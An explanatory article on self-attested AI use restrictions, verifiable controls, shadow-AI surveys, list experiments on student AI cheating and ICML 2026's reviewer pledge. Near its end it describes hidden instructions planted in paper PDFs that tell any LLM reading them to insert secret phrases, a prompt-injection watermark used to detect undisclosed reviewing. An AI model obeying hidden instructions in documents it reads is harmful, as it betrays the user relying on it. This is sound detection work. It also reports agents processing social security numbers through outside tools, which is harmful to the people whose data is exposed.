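# Self-attested use restrictions and verifiable usage controls for AI tools

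## What counts as a declared restriction and what counts as a verifiable control

A self-attested use restriction is a limit on the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that relies on the word of the person or organisation it binds. For example, employees accept policies against pasting client files into chatbots, customers tell AI companies what they want a model for, and AI companies promise to hold back their newest systems. A verifiable usage control is a measure that blocks a forbidden use, or leaves evidence of it that someone else can check. Many organisations use both, because promises are cheap to collect but often hard to test, while controls cost money, intrude on privacy and have gaps.

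Around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The report credited the parents with providing "age-appropriate toys", but the toy in question was a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, gives the official account in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The worker's department told OVIC that the worker had broken several provisions of its Acceptable Use of Technology Policy. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and claimed to have removed the names first.

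The department could not test that denial. Its logs listed the staff who had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device (nearly 900 people in the second half of 2023, or almost 13 per cent of the workforce), but not what they had typed. OVIC concluded from indirect evidence, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names. Names appeared throughout the passages that showed signs of ChatGPT use, investigators were told that the worker had typed in client names while showing colleagues the tool, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove every name and then put it back. The department still replied that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had entered names.

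The department's policy was a *use restriction*, a rule on who may use an AI tool, for what purpose, or with what data. The state's current wording is much plainer than anything the worker had to go by. Under OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), agencies should keep personal information out of public tools and enter other official information only if it is already public or approved for release.

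A *declared purpose* is what a person or organisation says it will use an AI tool for. In 2025 the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had permission to use public ChatGPT, and the agency called this use "short-term and limited". After a press report that the official had uploaded sensitive contracting documents, US senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to ask what the permitted scope had been and what "the actual scope" was.

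*Self-attestation* is a restricted party's statement that it complies, which nobody else checks, such as the child protection worker's denial. Such a statement can mislead without containing a lie. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on standards for AI governance, developers who report on themselves may disclose only favourable measurements or test on unrepresentative data, which turns the paperwork into "compliance theater".

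In Victoria, OVIC ordered the department to add *verifiable usage controls*. The department had to block 15 named tools for child protection staff, scan regularly for new ones, and report to OVIC four times between March 2025 and September 2026 on how well the measures worked.

Even a good control can test a claim only if the claim is precise enough to be proved false. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires four things to be specified before any check starts: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Zhao wrote these requirements for AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf), but they apply equally well to human users. The claim "Our staff do not put client data into chatbots" meets none of them. A checkable version would specify version 3 of the policy,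 chatbot use on department devices in March, the network's copy of outgoing text as the record, and the rule that one confirmed entry of client data refutes the claim.

### A scale from weak to strong

Controls differ in how much has to go wrong before a violation can stay hidden.

| Step | What it adds | What keeps a violation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned policy | A written rule | Silence. Nobody has to lie, and the user may never have read the rule |
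| Signed pledge | A personal promise | The user breaks the promise and says nothing |
| Disclosure duty | An obligation to report each use or breach | The user leaves the use out of a report, or reports falsely |
| Log held by the restricted party | A record of use | The restricted party omits, deletes or withholds an entry, or works outside the log |
| Log held by someone else | A record that the restricted party cannot edit | The log-keeper colludes or never looks, or the use happens where the log does not reach |
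| Outside audit | An independent reader who compares records with the rule | The auditor lies or misses the entry, or the records were incomplete to begin with |
| Technical block | A barrier to the forbidden use | The block fails, someone grants an exception, or the user goes round it |

Under a policy, a pledge or a disclosure duty, the checker learns only what the user chooses to disclose. OVIC expects agencies to notify it when staff have put personal information into a public tool, but an agency with no record of prompts can report only what its staff admit. In April 2024, the Victorian department's chief information officer asked the nearly 900 ChatGPT users for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. The lack of replies is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since many people ignore such emails, but it meant the department learned almost nothing about how they used the tool.

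How much a log improves verification depends on who keeps it. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories. In one, an agent makes two transmissions, both approved. In the other, it makes the same two and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so someone who reads only the log cannot tell whether every transmission had approval. Signing the log does not help, because a signature covers only the entries that are there. It is easier to refute the claim that every transmission had approval, since this takes only one authenticated transmission with no entry in a complete register of approvals.

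A log's place on the scale can also depend on who is being restricted. When the department enforces its policy on a caseworker, its network log is held by someone other than the restricted party, but when OVIC enforces privacy law on the department, the restricted party holds that log itself.

An outside auditor can only check what the records contain, and one who samples one record in a hundred will usually miss a single violation. Still, an audit means that covering up a violation requires a false record or a second person's help.

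Blocks have a different weakness, which is that people can be exempted from them. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the US Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but CISA's acting director had personally requested special permission to use it. Warnings from automated sensors, which the director did not run, brought the uploads to light. The block that OVIC ordered was also incomplete, since its list left out AI features built into common search engines. No block on an office network covers a private phone, and the same limit applies to *record completeness*, meaning whether a log covers all the use that took place.

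Software can enforce a written policy by blocking operations that violate it. In *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025), several language models read an AI agent's privacy policy and vote on which data the agent may collect and under what conditions, for what purposes it may process them, to whom it may pass them, and how long it may keep them. A program on the user's device then compares the agent's actual data flows with the result. Many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process US social security numbers through outside tools, and many of the written policies had no explicit safeguard for such data. The program blocked those operations anyway. However, it can only do so if it recognises the sensitive data, and Zheng and colleagues assume that the model provider and the outside tools follow the protocol, so the control still depends partly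 on trust.

### Use, content and purpose

A check may establish that someone used a tool, what they asked it to do, or why. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. The Victorian network logs established only that someone had used a tool.

Checking what content staff share with AI tools requires closer inspection of outgoing data. Illingworth, citing Dutch broadcasters, reports in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that in 2025 the Dutch city of Eindhoven found from a sample of its outgoing traffic that staff had uploaded residents' personal data to public AI sites. The sample proved that the uploads had happened, but the council said it could not establish their total volume. A later press report put it at more than 1,000 documents in one month.

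Purpose is the hardest to establish, because the same prompt can serve a permitted or a forbidden end. A request to find the weak points in a piece of network software reads the same whether it comes from the company that runs the software or from someone planning to break in. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) analyzed the same problem in medical records, which US law lets hospital staff use only for listed purposes such as treatment. An auditor sees only what a physician does, so the auditor cannot be certain of the purpose but can sometimes rule one out.

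Their method treats the physician as a planner. In each state *q*, the planner chooses an action *a* and earns a reward *r(q, a)*, which measures how well the action serves one purpose, such as treatment. An action counts as being for treatment if it belongs to a plan that maximises the expected total reward (with later rewards discounted) and the plan would do worse without it.

Suppose a hospital physician sends a patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns, which detects bone damage from X-rays. If the patient had not yet had an X-ray, the practice could do nothing with the record, so treatment cannot have been the purpose. The same is true if the X-ray already showed the problem plainly, because the referral was redundant. But if the referral could have improved the diagnosis, the auditor cannot tell whether the physician wanted a diagnosis or the fee.

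The wording of a purpose rule determines what an auditor can prove. Under a rule such as "only for treatment", an auditor can sometimes prove a violation by showing that the action fits no permitted purpose, but can never fully prove compliance. Under a rule such as "not for marketing", the auditor can sometimes prove compliance by showing that the action could not have served marketing, but will struggle to prove a violation.

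Courts and employers still judge purpose, and they infer it from the circumstances. *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (胡, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, describes a case before the Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing. An insurance company had dismissed Ms Wu, who worked on its legal staff, for uploading a table of internal audit findings to an outside AI tool. Neither side disputed the upload, but her purpose mattered because the company's own rules made intent part of the offence. The court considered her job and the table, which held brief summaries she was entitled to see, and concluded that she had meant to do her work better and had not intended to leak anything.

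### When a rule deters

A simple condition from the economics of law enforcement links the scale of controls to behaviour. Let *p* be the *detection probability*, the chance that someone finds a given violation, let *F* be the penalty, and let *g* be the user's gain from breaking the rule. A self-interested user complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

Suppose a caseworker can save 90 minutes, which they value at $60, by breaking a rule against pasting client files into a chatbot. If caught, they would be dismissed and lose $30,000, so the rule deters them if the chance of being caught is above 60/30,000, or one in 500. If the employer sees only website visits, and learns of one violation in 1,000 because a reader notices odd text, the expected penalty is $30, which is less than the $60 gain. If the employer starts logging prompts and the chance rises to one in 200, the expected penalty becomes $150,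 which is more than the gain. If the sanction were only a warning that cost the caseworker $600, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 10 per cent.

The gain must be measured over the same period as the check. A caseworker who pastes 150 files a year gains $9,000. A single annual review with a 20 per cent chance of detection carries an expected penalty of $6,000, which is too little to offset that gain, even though the stakes look frightening for the caseworker. Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection that the user believes in, which may be far from the true one.

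The condition leaves out a lot. Taken literally, it implies that nobody keeps a promise against their own interest unless someone checks, but honest people routinely do, and signed pledges are meant for them. It also assumes that users weigh the consequences before they act. The child protection worker had used ChatGPT regularly for about a month by the worker's own account, and for three or four months or longer by the team's. Such regular use may be closer to habit than to a decision.

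Social norms can also work against the rule. Colleagues knew about the worker's use and had watched demonstrations of it, but it was a legal officer reading the court report who spotted the problem. Although many people had detected the use, *p* in the condition stayed low because detection by a colleague has little effect if the colleague sees nothing to report.

Unclear rules do the most damage because they weaken both sides of the calculation. OVIC found that the Victorian department had no specific rule on AI tools when the worker drafted the report. The department's October 2023 guidance forbade staff to enter client information but also told them to weigh benefits and risks for themselves, which in OVIC's view weakened the ban. A penalty also does not deter if a court will reverse it, however high *p* is. In the Beijing case, Ms Wu had signed a confidentiality agreement, but no company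 rule expressly barred outside AI tools and the company had given no training on them. The court ordered the company to continue her contract and make up her lost pay.

### Who restricts whom

Promises about AI use arise in several main relationships, and who holds the records differs between them. An employer restricts its employees and usually runs the network they work on, but not their phones. An institution such as a university or a scientific conference restricts members who work on their own machines. When a reviewer for ICML, a machine-learning conference, pledges not to use AI, the organisers normally see only the finished review. A provider of AI models restricts its customers. It can often read their prompts, so it is well placed to judge the content but not the customer's purpose.

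The fourth relationship is between the public and the developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. The developer makes promises about its own conduct and also holds nearly all the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that owners and users of large computing clusters declare what they own and run, and that verifiers check whether those declarations are correct and complete. A verifier can test correctness on the material the developer hands over, but needs evidence from a source the developer does not control to test completeness.

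## How much unapproved AI use surveys find at work, and how much they miss

Most estimates of *shadow AI*, AI tools that people use for work without their employer's approval, come from employee surveys. The answers are self-attestations, like the child protection worker's denial, although an anonymous respondent risks far less by telling the truth. Depending on the survey, between a quarter and four fifths of employees admit to using such tools. Most of the surveys come from companies that sell security software or IT services, and the published results usually paraphrase the question.

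The lowest single figure comes from 1Password (2025), which sells password and access-management software. About 27 per cent of its respondents had used AI tools that their company had not approved, according to Help Net Security's *Employees keep finding new ways around company access controls*. Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace IT services, surveyed staff at large organisations in 12 countries and put the share who use AI outside the IT department's control at between a fifth and a third, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. BlackFog, whose software stops data from leaving a company's devices, reported 49 per cent. The cybersecurity news site Cybernews reported 59 per cent, and EMARKETER's *Employee data most at risk from unapproved AI use* describes its survey method. The highest figure, 80 per cent, comes from UpGuard, which sells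 security-risk software, and is reported in TechIntelPro's *UpGuard report*. The market research firm IDC (2025) instead counted employees who use free AI tools at work or pay for their own.

| Sponsor | Sample | Date | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in the US, Canada, the UK, Germany, France and Singapore | 2025 report | Having used AI tools that their company had not approved | 27% |
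| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers | December 2025 and January 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's governance | 20% to 33% |
| IDC | Employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | April 2025 | Using free AI tools at work; using tools they pay for privately | 39%; 17% |
| BlackFog | 1,000 UK and 1,000 US employees, at companies with more than 500 staff | November 2025 | Using AI tools at work that their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
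| Cybernews | 1,003 US employees aged 18 to 74 | August 2025 | Using unapproved AI tools at work | 59% |

### Why the answers differ so much

Random sampling error explains little of the range in survey results, since with 1,003 respondents it is about 3 percentage points either way. Nationality does not explain the range either. Among 1Password's US respondents, 25 per cent had used unapproved AI tools, less than half the Cybernews figure for the US.

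A question about whether someone has *ever* used an unapproved tool should produce a higher figure than a question about weekly use, because it also counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. But 1Password's result, which seems closest to an "ever" measure, is among the lowest, so something else must outweigh the effect of the time period.

The word "unapproved" is ambiguous, because a tool may be neither approved nor banned if nobody has decided. Rocking Robots' *Shadow AI at work* reports that 23 per cent of employers in the Cybernews survey had no official AI guidelines. Employees at such a workplace are in roughly the position Ms Wu was in in the Beijing case, where no chatbot had been approved or forbidden. Two of them who use the same tool in the same way can give opposite answers, depending on whether they take "unapproved" to mean banned or just not approved. If everyone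 at these workplaces said they used unapproved tools, they would account for as many as 23 of Cybernews's 59 percentage points, even though none of them had broken a rule.

Some surveys ask directly about broken rules, but their results can also be hard to interpret. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44 per cent of employees have used AI in ways that contravene policies, but that only 41 per cent report having a policy on generative AI. More people therefore appear to have broken a policy than to have one. Respondents may have had older rules in mind, such as those on confidential data. The two percentages may also describe different groups, since KPMG cites a press article whose headline refers to workers who use AI.

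Survey results also depend on who is sampled. IBM (2025) commissioned a survey of 4,000 office workers in the Americas, but only those already familiar with AI tools could take part, which excluded the people least likely to use a chatbot, approved or not. Sample selection does not explain the gap between the Cybernews and 1Password results, however, because 1Password surveyed desk workers, who probably have more use for chatbots than employees in general. A headline percentage does not show the remaining explanations, which are the exact question, the questions asked before it and how each panel recruited its members.

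Surveying managers and IT staff is a poor substitute for surveying employees. In the 1Password survey, few security teams thought their company lacked an AI policy, but far more employees said they had never seen one. An executive who estimates how many staff break the rules is guessing at behaviour that staff have reason to hide, and may be wrong even about whether staff know the rules.

Even a well-worded survey question gives an ambiguous result if it is unclear which group the percentage refers to. Lenovo announced that more than 70 per cent of employees use AI weekly, "with up to one third operating beyond IT oversight". Hinks (2026), in *AI use in organisations is ‘uncontrolled’*, takes this as a third of the weekly users, or about 23 per cent of all employees. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* takes it as up to a third of all workers.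 The highest percentage of all is also ambiguous. According to APMdigest, ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, found that 93 per cent of employees in the US and Canada had put information into AI tools without approval, but it is unclear whether the missing approval was for the tool or for sharing the information.

Nearly every survey sponsor gains when employers worry about shadow AI. Channel Insider's *Blackfog* reports BlackFog's survey results together with the company's recent launch of a product for detecting shadow AI. This commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at the survey questions, but it does not reliably produce a high number. 1Password also sells controls, and its figure is less than half of Cybernews's.

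Survey figures can also change when others repeat them. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) correctly reported a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study's finding that workers at 90 per cent of companies used chatbots. A day later, Allwork.Space misreported the figure as a share of workers in its headline, *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025). The two measures can differ greatly. If ten companies employ 100 people each, and one person at each of nine companies uses a chatbot, then workers at 90 per cent of the companies use chatbots, but only 0.9 per cent of all the workers do.

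The telecoms company Verizon's figure, which rose from 15 to 45 per cent, reportedly tracks how often people use AI on corporate devices. It is also cited as a measure of shadow AI, but it could include the use of approved tools.

### Who uses unapproved tools, and why

Senior staff are the most likely to say they use unapproved AI tools. In the Cybernews survey, 93 per cent of executives and senior managers said they used them, against 73 per cent of managers and 62 per cent of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. UpGuard found that senior leaders were 50 per cent more likely than other staff to use them, and 90 per cent of the security leaders in its survey said they did so.

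BlackFog's results suggest one reason senior people report more unapproved use. Among top executives, 69 per cent put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37 per cent of administrative staff. Senior people may also be readier to admit unapproved use, since an executive has less to fear than a trainee and may assume that their own decision to use a tool amounts to approval. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because they record only what people admit.

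Many employees lack an approved tool that does the job. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 52 per cent of Cybernews's respondents said their employer provided approved AI tools, and only 33 per cent said those tools fully met their needs. Lenovo's respondents also complained of missing tools and training. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI risks rise* reports that 63 per cent of BlackFog's respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option, and 60 per cent would accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline. These last two figures help explain why employees break the rules, but they measure attitudes rather than how many employees do so.

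The deterrence condition, *p* × *F* > *g*, shows why supplying a good tool can work better than watching staff more closely. The caseworker in the earlier example gained $60 from the 90 minutes that a forbidden chatbot saved. If an approved tool saved 80 of those minutes, the forbidden one would save only ten more, worth about $6.70. With dismissal still costing the caseworker $30,000, the detection probability needed to deter them would fall from one in 500 to about one in 4,500.

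Of the employees who used unapproved tools in the Cybernews survey, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Another 16 per cent said their manager did not care, according to *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces*. Nearly three quarters of these users therefore expected no trouble from the person best placed to notice, so the penalty they expected was close to zero however good the company's monitoring was. These figures come from the employees themselves, who may overstate their manager's support to excuse their own behaviour.

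The 57 per cent figure for direct managers' support is a share of only the people who use unapproved tools, and equals about 34 per cent of all the employees surveyed. TechRadar's *Is shadow AI a threat to your business?* left out that restriction and wrote that 57 per cent of workers' direct managers support unapproved AI.

Ignorance of the risks explains less of this unapproved use. In the Cybernews survey, 89 per cent of employees said they knew that AI tools carried risks such as data breaches, yet three quarters of the people using unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information with them. Confusion about the rules may play a larger part, since more than a third of 1Password's respondents admitted they did not always follow their company's AI rules, and some were unsure what the rules were.

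### Why asking about other people does not settle it

All of these surveys miss employees who use unapproved tools and deny it. *Social desirability bias* is respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good, to the researcher or to themselves. It can persist even when researchers promise anonymity, because some people do not believe the promise and others do not want to admit the behaviour even privately. The best evidence on how it affects reports of AI use comes from students.

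In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) noted that estimates of AI use within the same setting differed by up to 40 percentage points, and that nearly all of them came from asking people about themselves. They therefore asked 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 per cent said they used AI, and 90 per cent believed that the average student did.

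*Are students hiding their AI use?*, from the researchers' university, the University of Chicago, explains that the two figures should be about equal because every respondent is also a peer of the other respondents, so both figures estimate the same quantity. The researchers attribute much of the gap to students who hide their use.

But a gap can open without any lying. Let *S* be the share who report using AI, *T* the true share, and *P* the share that students believe their peers to be. Then

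*P* − *S* = (*P* − *T*) + (*T* − *S*).

The first bracket is how far students overestimate their peers' use, and the second is how far they underreport their own. The survey gives only the sum, 30 points. That sum is equally consistent with any true share from 60 per cent, where the whole gap is overestimation, to 90 per cent, where it is all underreporting.

Students may well overestimate how much their peers use ChatGPT, because use in a lecture is visible to everyone sitting behind, and non-users are easy to overlook. The Hechinger Report compares the result with research showing that students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

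The wording is also a problem. The Hechinger Report describes the 90 per cent as the share of students who believed that *the average student* uses AI, which is different from an estimate that 90 per cent of students use it. Suppose that 60 of 100 students use AI and that all 100 know this. Sixty will say that they use AI, but all 100 can truthfully say that the average student does, because most students do. The two figures would differ by 40 points even though every answer was true.

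How students understood "average" in a yes-or-no question cannot be the whole explanation, because they also gave different answers about how often they and their peers used AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas, one of the authors, says that the largest group reported using AI themselves on zero or one day a week, but that the median answer for peers was four to five days. Students may still have overestimated their peers' use, which could account for much of the gap.

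To find out which explanation was right, the researchers showed the gap to a separate sample of 98 undergraduates and asked what had caused it. Most cited shame, and some wrote that admitting AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone. One respondent instead thought that a small group of heavy users leads everyone else to assume that most students rely on AI. These answers make underreporting plausible, but they are opinions about other people's motives and can't be used to calculate how much of the 30-point gap is due to underreporting. Imas estimates the true share at about 90 per cent, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on laptops in class, but accepts that only records from students' computers could settle the question.

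*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction and calls the result an "underreporting index". That name is accurate only if students know how much their peers use AI, but they may base their answers as much on gossip as on observation.

### How a list experiment works

A *list experiment* estimates how common a sensitive behaviour is without requiring respondents to admit to it or guess about other people. An employer could use one to estimate how many staff have pasted client data into an unapproved chatbot.

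1. A researcher writes four harmless statements, such as "I travel to work by train" and "I have worked here for more than five years".
2. The researcher assigns 600 employees at random to two groups of 300.
3. Employees in the control group see the four harmless statements. Employees in the treatment group see the same four and a fifth: "I have pasted client data into an AI tool that my employer has not approved."
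4. Everyone reports only *how many* of the statements are true of them, never which ones.
5. The researcher subtracts the control group's average count from the treatment group's.

An employee in the treatment group who answers "two" has revealed nothing about client data, since any two of the five statements could be true. But the groups are alike on average, so the harmless statements should add equally to both counts. The estimated prevalence is therefore

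mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it.

Suppose the control group averages 1.80 true statements per person and the treatment group 2.05. Across 300 people, those averages give totals of 540 and 615. The 75 additional true statements must come from the fifth item, so an estimated 75 of the 300 people, or 25 per cent, have pasted client data.

The price of this secrecy is precision. Counts vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to the sensitive item, and the subtraction carries over that variation from both groups. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, which is about what student studies have found, the standard error of the difference is

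√(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.082.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 16 percentage points, each way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 41 per cent. The employer would know that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

If the same 600 people had answered a direct question truthfully, the margin of error would have been only 3.5 points. The list experiment would need about 6,400 people in each group to match that. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method to test the beliefs of language models, also describes the need for large samples as one of the method's traditional limits.

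The arithmetic is valid only if three conditions hold. Assignment must be random, so that the groups differ on the harmless items only by chance. The sensitive item must not change how people answer the harmless ones, which survey researchers call a *design effect*. Respondents must also count honestly, which they are least likely to do at the extremes, because an employee for whom all five statements are true would reveal the sensitive one by answering "five". Researchers therefore include one harmless statement that most people will reject and another that most will accept.

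People can also misunderstand the task. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that methods for reducing social desirability bias sometimes confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive than it did before. Philip Newton of Swansea University saw such confusion in a pilot for a list experiment on cheating. An attention check asked participants how many of several statements were true. Only the fifth was true, so the correct answer was one, but many participants answered "five", the number of the true statement. Before the main study, Newton replaced the statements' numbers with letters and added an example.

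### What students reveal when they do not have to admit it

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. Every group saw harmless statements about things such as top marks and plans for summer courses. One treatment group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and another saw one about intending to. The researchers then asked the control group directly, in yes-or-no questions, whether they had cheated with ChatGPT and whether they intended to.

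The control group averaged 1.821 true statements, and the group with the statement about past cheating averaged 2.058. The difference gives an estimate that 23.7 per cent of students had cheated. When asked directly, only 9.6 per cent admitted it. Nguyen and Goto describe the indirect figure as almost three times the direct one, which fits the two estimates but suggests more certainty than the data support. The indirect figure has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 37 per cent. The interval for the gap between the two methods runs from barely above zero to about 28 points.

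The list experiment found no under-reporting of intentions to cheat in future. It estimated that 21.6 per cent of students intended to, and 22.5 per cent said so when asked directly. The university punished a first offence with failure in the subject and could expel repeat offenders, so students may have hidden only what could already get them into trouble. If so, concealment depends more on the prospect of punishment than on embarrassment about AI.

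The study's results for smaller groups show how easily such estimates go wrong. An estimated 33 per cent or so of female students in their later years had cheated, 43 points higher than the estimate for women in their first two years, which must therefore have been about minus 10 per cent. Prevalence can't be negative, so that figure reflects random variation in the counts of harmless statements, and comparisons between the study's subgroups deserve little weight.

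*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025), a British study, found a very similar overall result. Newton recruited undergraduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research anonymously. In August 2024, 616 of them reported how many of six harmless statements applied to them. Another 640 did the same with a seventh statement added, which said they had used AI to cheat on an assessment in the past year. Newton offered the second group "0 or 7" as a single answer, because either number alone would reveal whether a person had cheated. The indirect estimate was 21.9 per cent, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, against 8.9 per cent from a direct question.

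Some of that difference may come from confusion about the rules. The direct question allowed a third answer, that the student had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating, and 9.4 per cent chose it. Together with the students who said yes, they make up 18.3 per cent, not far from the indirect estimate. The list experiment had no such option, so unsure students had to either count the item or leave it out. If many counted it, the indirect estimate includes students who were unsure whether they had cheated, as well as those who would hide it when asked directly.

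The students' own descriptions support this reading. When Newton asked how they had used AI, the most common answer was planning an assignment or finding ideas, with 44 comments, while 29 described having AI write the main content. One student called it cheating to have AI turn their own research notes into a first draft, while another who had used AI to paraphrase an essay insisted that this was not cheating. Yet 85 per cent of the students believed they knew their university's rules.

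The largest study appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues analysed answers from more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 US research universities, as Kapoor reports in an interview with Chirikov. About two thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9 per cent of those users had cheated with it, which would be around 6 per cent of all the students. Among daily users, 26 per cent had cheated with AI, compared with 7 per cent of monthly users, but Chirikov does not know whether frequent use leads to cheating or students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

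The researchers also used an indirect method, but their estimate is far lower than Newton's 26.4 per cent for AI users, even though the two studies cover overlapping periods. With a sample of 95,000, random error is small, but Chirikov calls the figure conservative because it misses students who don't recognise that they broke a rule. The setting may also have mattered, since a consortium of universities ran the American survey, while Newton's respondents dealt with a website that had no power to discipline them. The data are also from spring 2024, which Chirikov describes as "a past life already". A commentary in Times Higher Education cautions against concluding from such data that biology students, whose reported cheating was especially low, are fundamentally different from other students.

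Some students admit to cheating even when a survey uses no special technique to encourage honesty. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the students in an anonymous survey said they had cheated with AI-generated code, and the researchers concluded that students are not shy about admitting it. Only one of the 15 students they invited to an interview accepted. Students who would admit to cheating anonymously may not want to tell an interviewer.

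Respondents look more compliant when a survey asks directly what they would do in future. Edinburgh Napier University surveyed more than 6,000 students at UK universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67 per cent said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Only 5.2 per cent of habitual users admitted using it always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden. The 67 per cent in effect made an unsigned pledge, and the survey figure doesn't show how many would keep it.

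### How far this carries over to employees

In both the Vietnamese and the British study, the indirect estimate was about 2.5 times the direct one. That ratio cannot hold for every survey, because the more people already admit to a behaviour, the fewer are left to hide it. Applying it to the workplace figures would raise 1Password's 27 per cent to 67 per cent, which is conceivable, but it would raise Cybernews's 59 per cent to an impossible 146 per cent.

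The questions also carry different stigmas. The students had to say that they had "cheated", a word that condemns the act. An employee who reports using an "unapproved" tool may mean only that the IT department has been slow to approve it, and may have their manager's permission. Employees would probably hide more if asked whether they had pasted a client's medical file into such a tool, because that question is more like the one about cheating.

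Imas points out that employees may also exaggerate their AI use when their employer encourages it, because they feel they ought to be using it more. An employee could then overstate their total AI use and understate the unapproved part in the same questionnaire. It is therefore unsafe to treat every workplace figure as a minimum, especially where a survey mixes approved and unapproved use.

Even in anonymous surveys, people hide AI use from a direct question when admitting it could hurt them, so an employer that asks its own staff by name should expect to miss more than these researchers did. Surveys also miss people who do not know that they broke a rule. An employee may not realize that a meeting app sends recordings to an AI model, or that the company approved only the paid version of a chatbot. No questioning technique can reveal what the respondent does not know, but network records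 sometimes can.

Employee surveys could measure unreported use much better than they do now by including a list experiment. If Lenovo had split its 6,000 respondents into two equal groups for one, the margin of error would have been about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap as large as those in Vietnam and Britain. The sensitive statement would have to name a specific act, such as pasting customer records into a personal chatbot account, so that respondents did not have to decide what "unapproved" meant.

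## No-AI pledges and disclosure rules tested against detection

In academic publishing, reviewers and authors declare how they use AI and then submit a text that someone can examine. This sometimes makes it possible to check whether a particular person kept a promise, whereas surveys can only estimate how many people break a rule. The best-documented case is ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers could pledge not to use AI.

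### How ICML tested the pledge

ICML received 24,661 papers that year and had about 17,900 reviewers. Researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use large language models (LLMs). *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40 per cent of 74 past reviewers strongly preferred a ban, while about 30 per cent strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use.

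ICML's organisers wrote two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive one let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML warned that anyone who broke their assigned policy could have their own submissions rejected.

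*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) states that the ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was acceptable. But *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 486 reviewers who joined late had to follow the ban.

The organisers tested the pledge with a hidden watermark:

1. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000.
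2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any LLM to include both phrases in its review.
3. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases usually came with it.
4. The organisers searched each review for its paper's two phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was commenting on it.

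Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* to avoid a weakness of detectors that judge writing style. Those detectors will repeatedly flag someone who naturally writes like a chatbot. Randomly drawn phrases don't depend on how anyone writes, so the organisers could limit the risk of a false accusation without making assumptions about their reviewers' prose.

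Suppose that a human-written review happens to contain *k* phrases from a dictionary of *N*. The chance that both of the paper's secret phrases are among them is

*k*(*k* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

With *k* = 8 and *N* = 170,000, this is about 1 in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000. The number of phrases, eight, is an assumption, but the organisers also calculated a chance of 0.0001.

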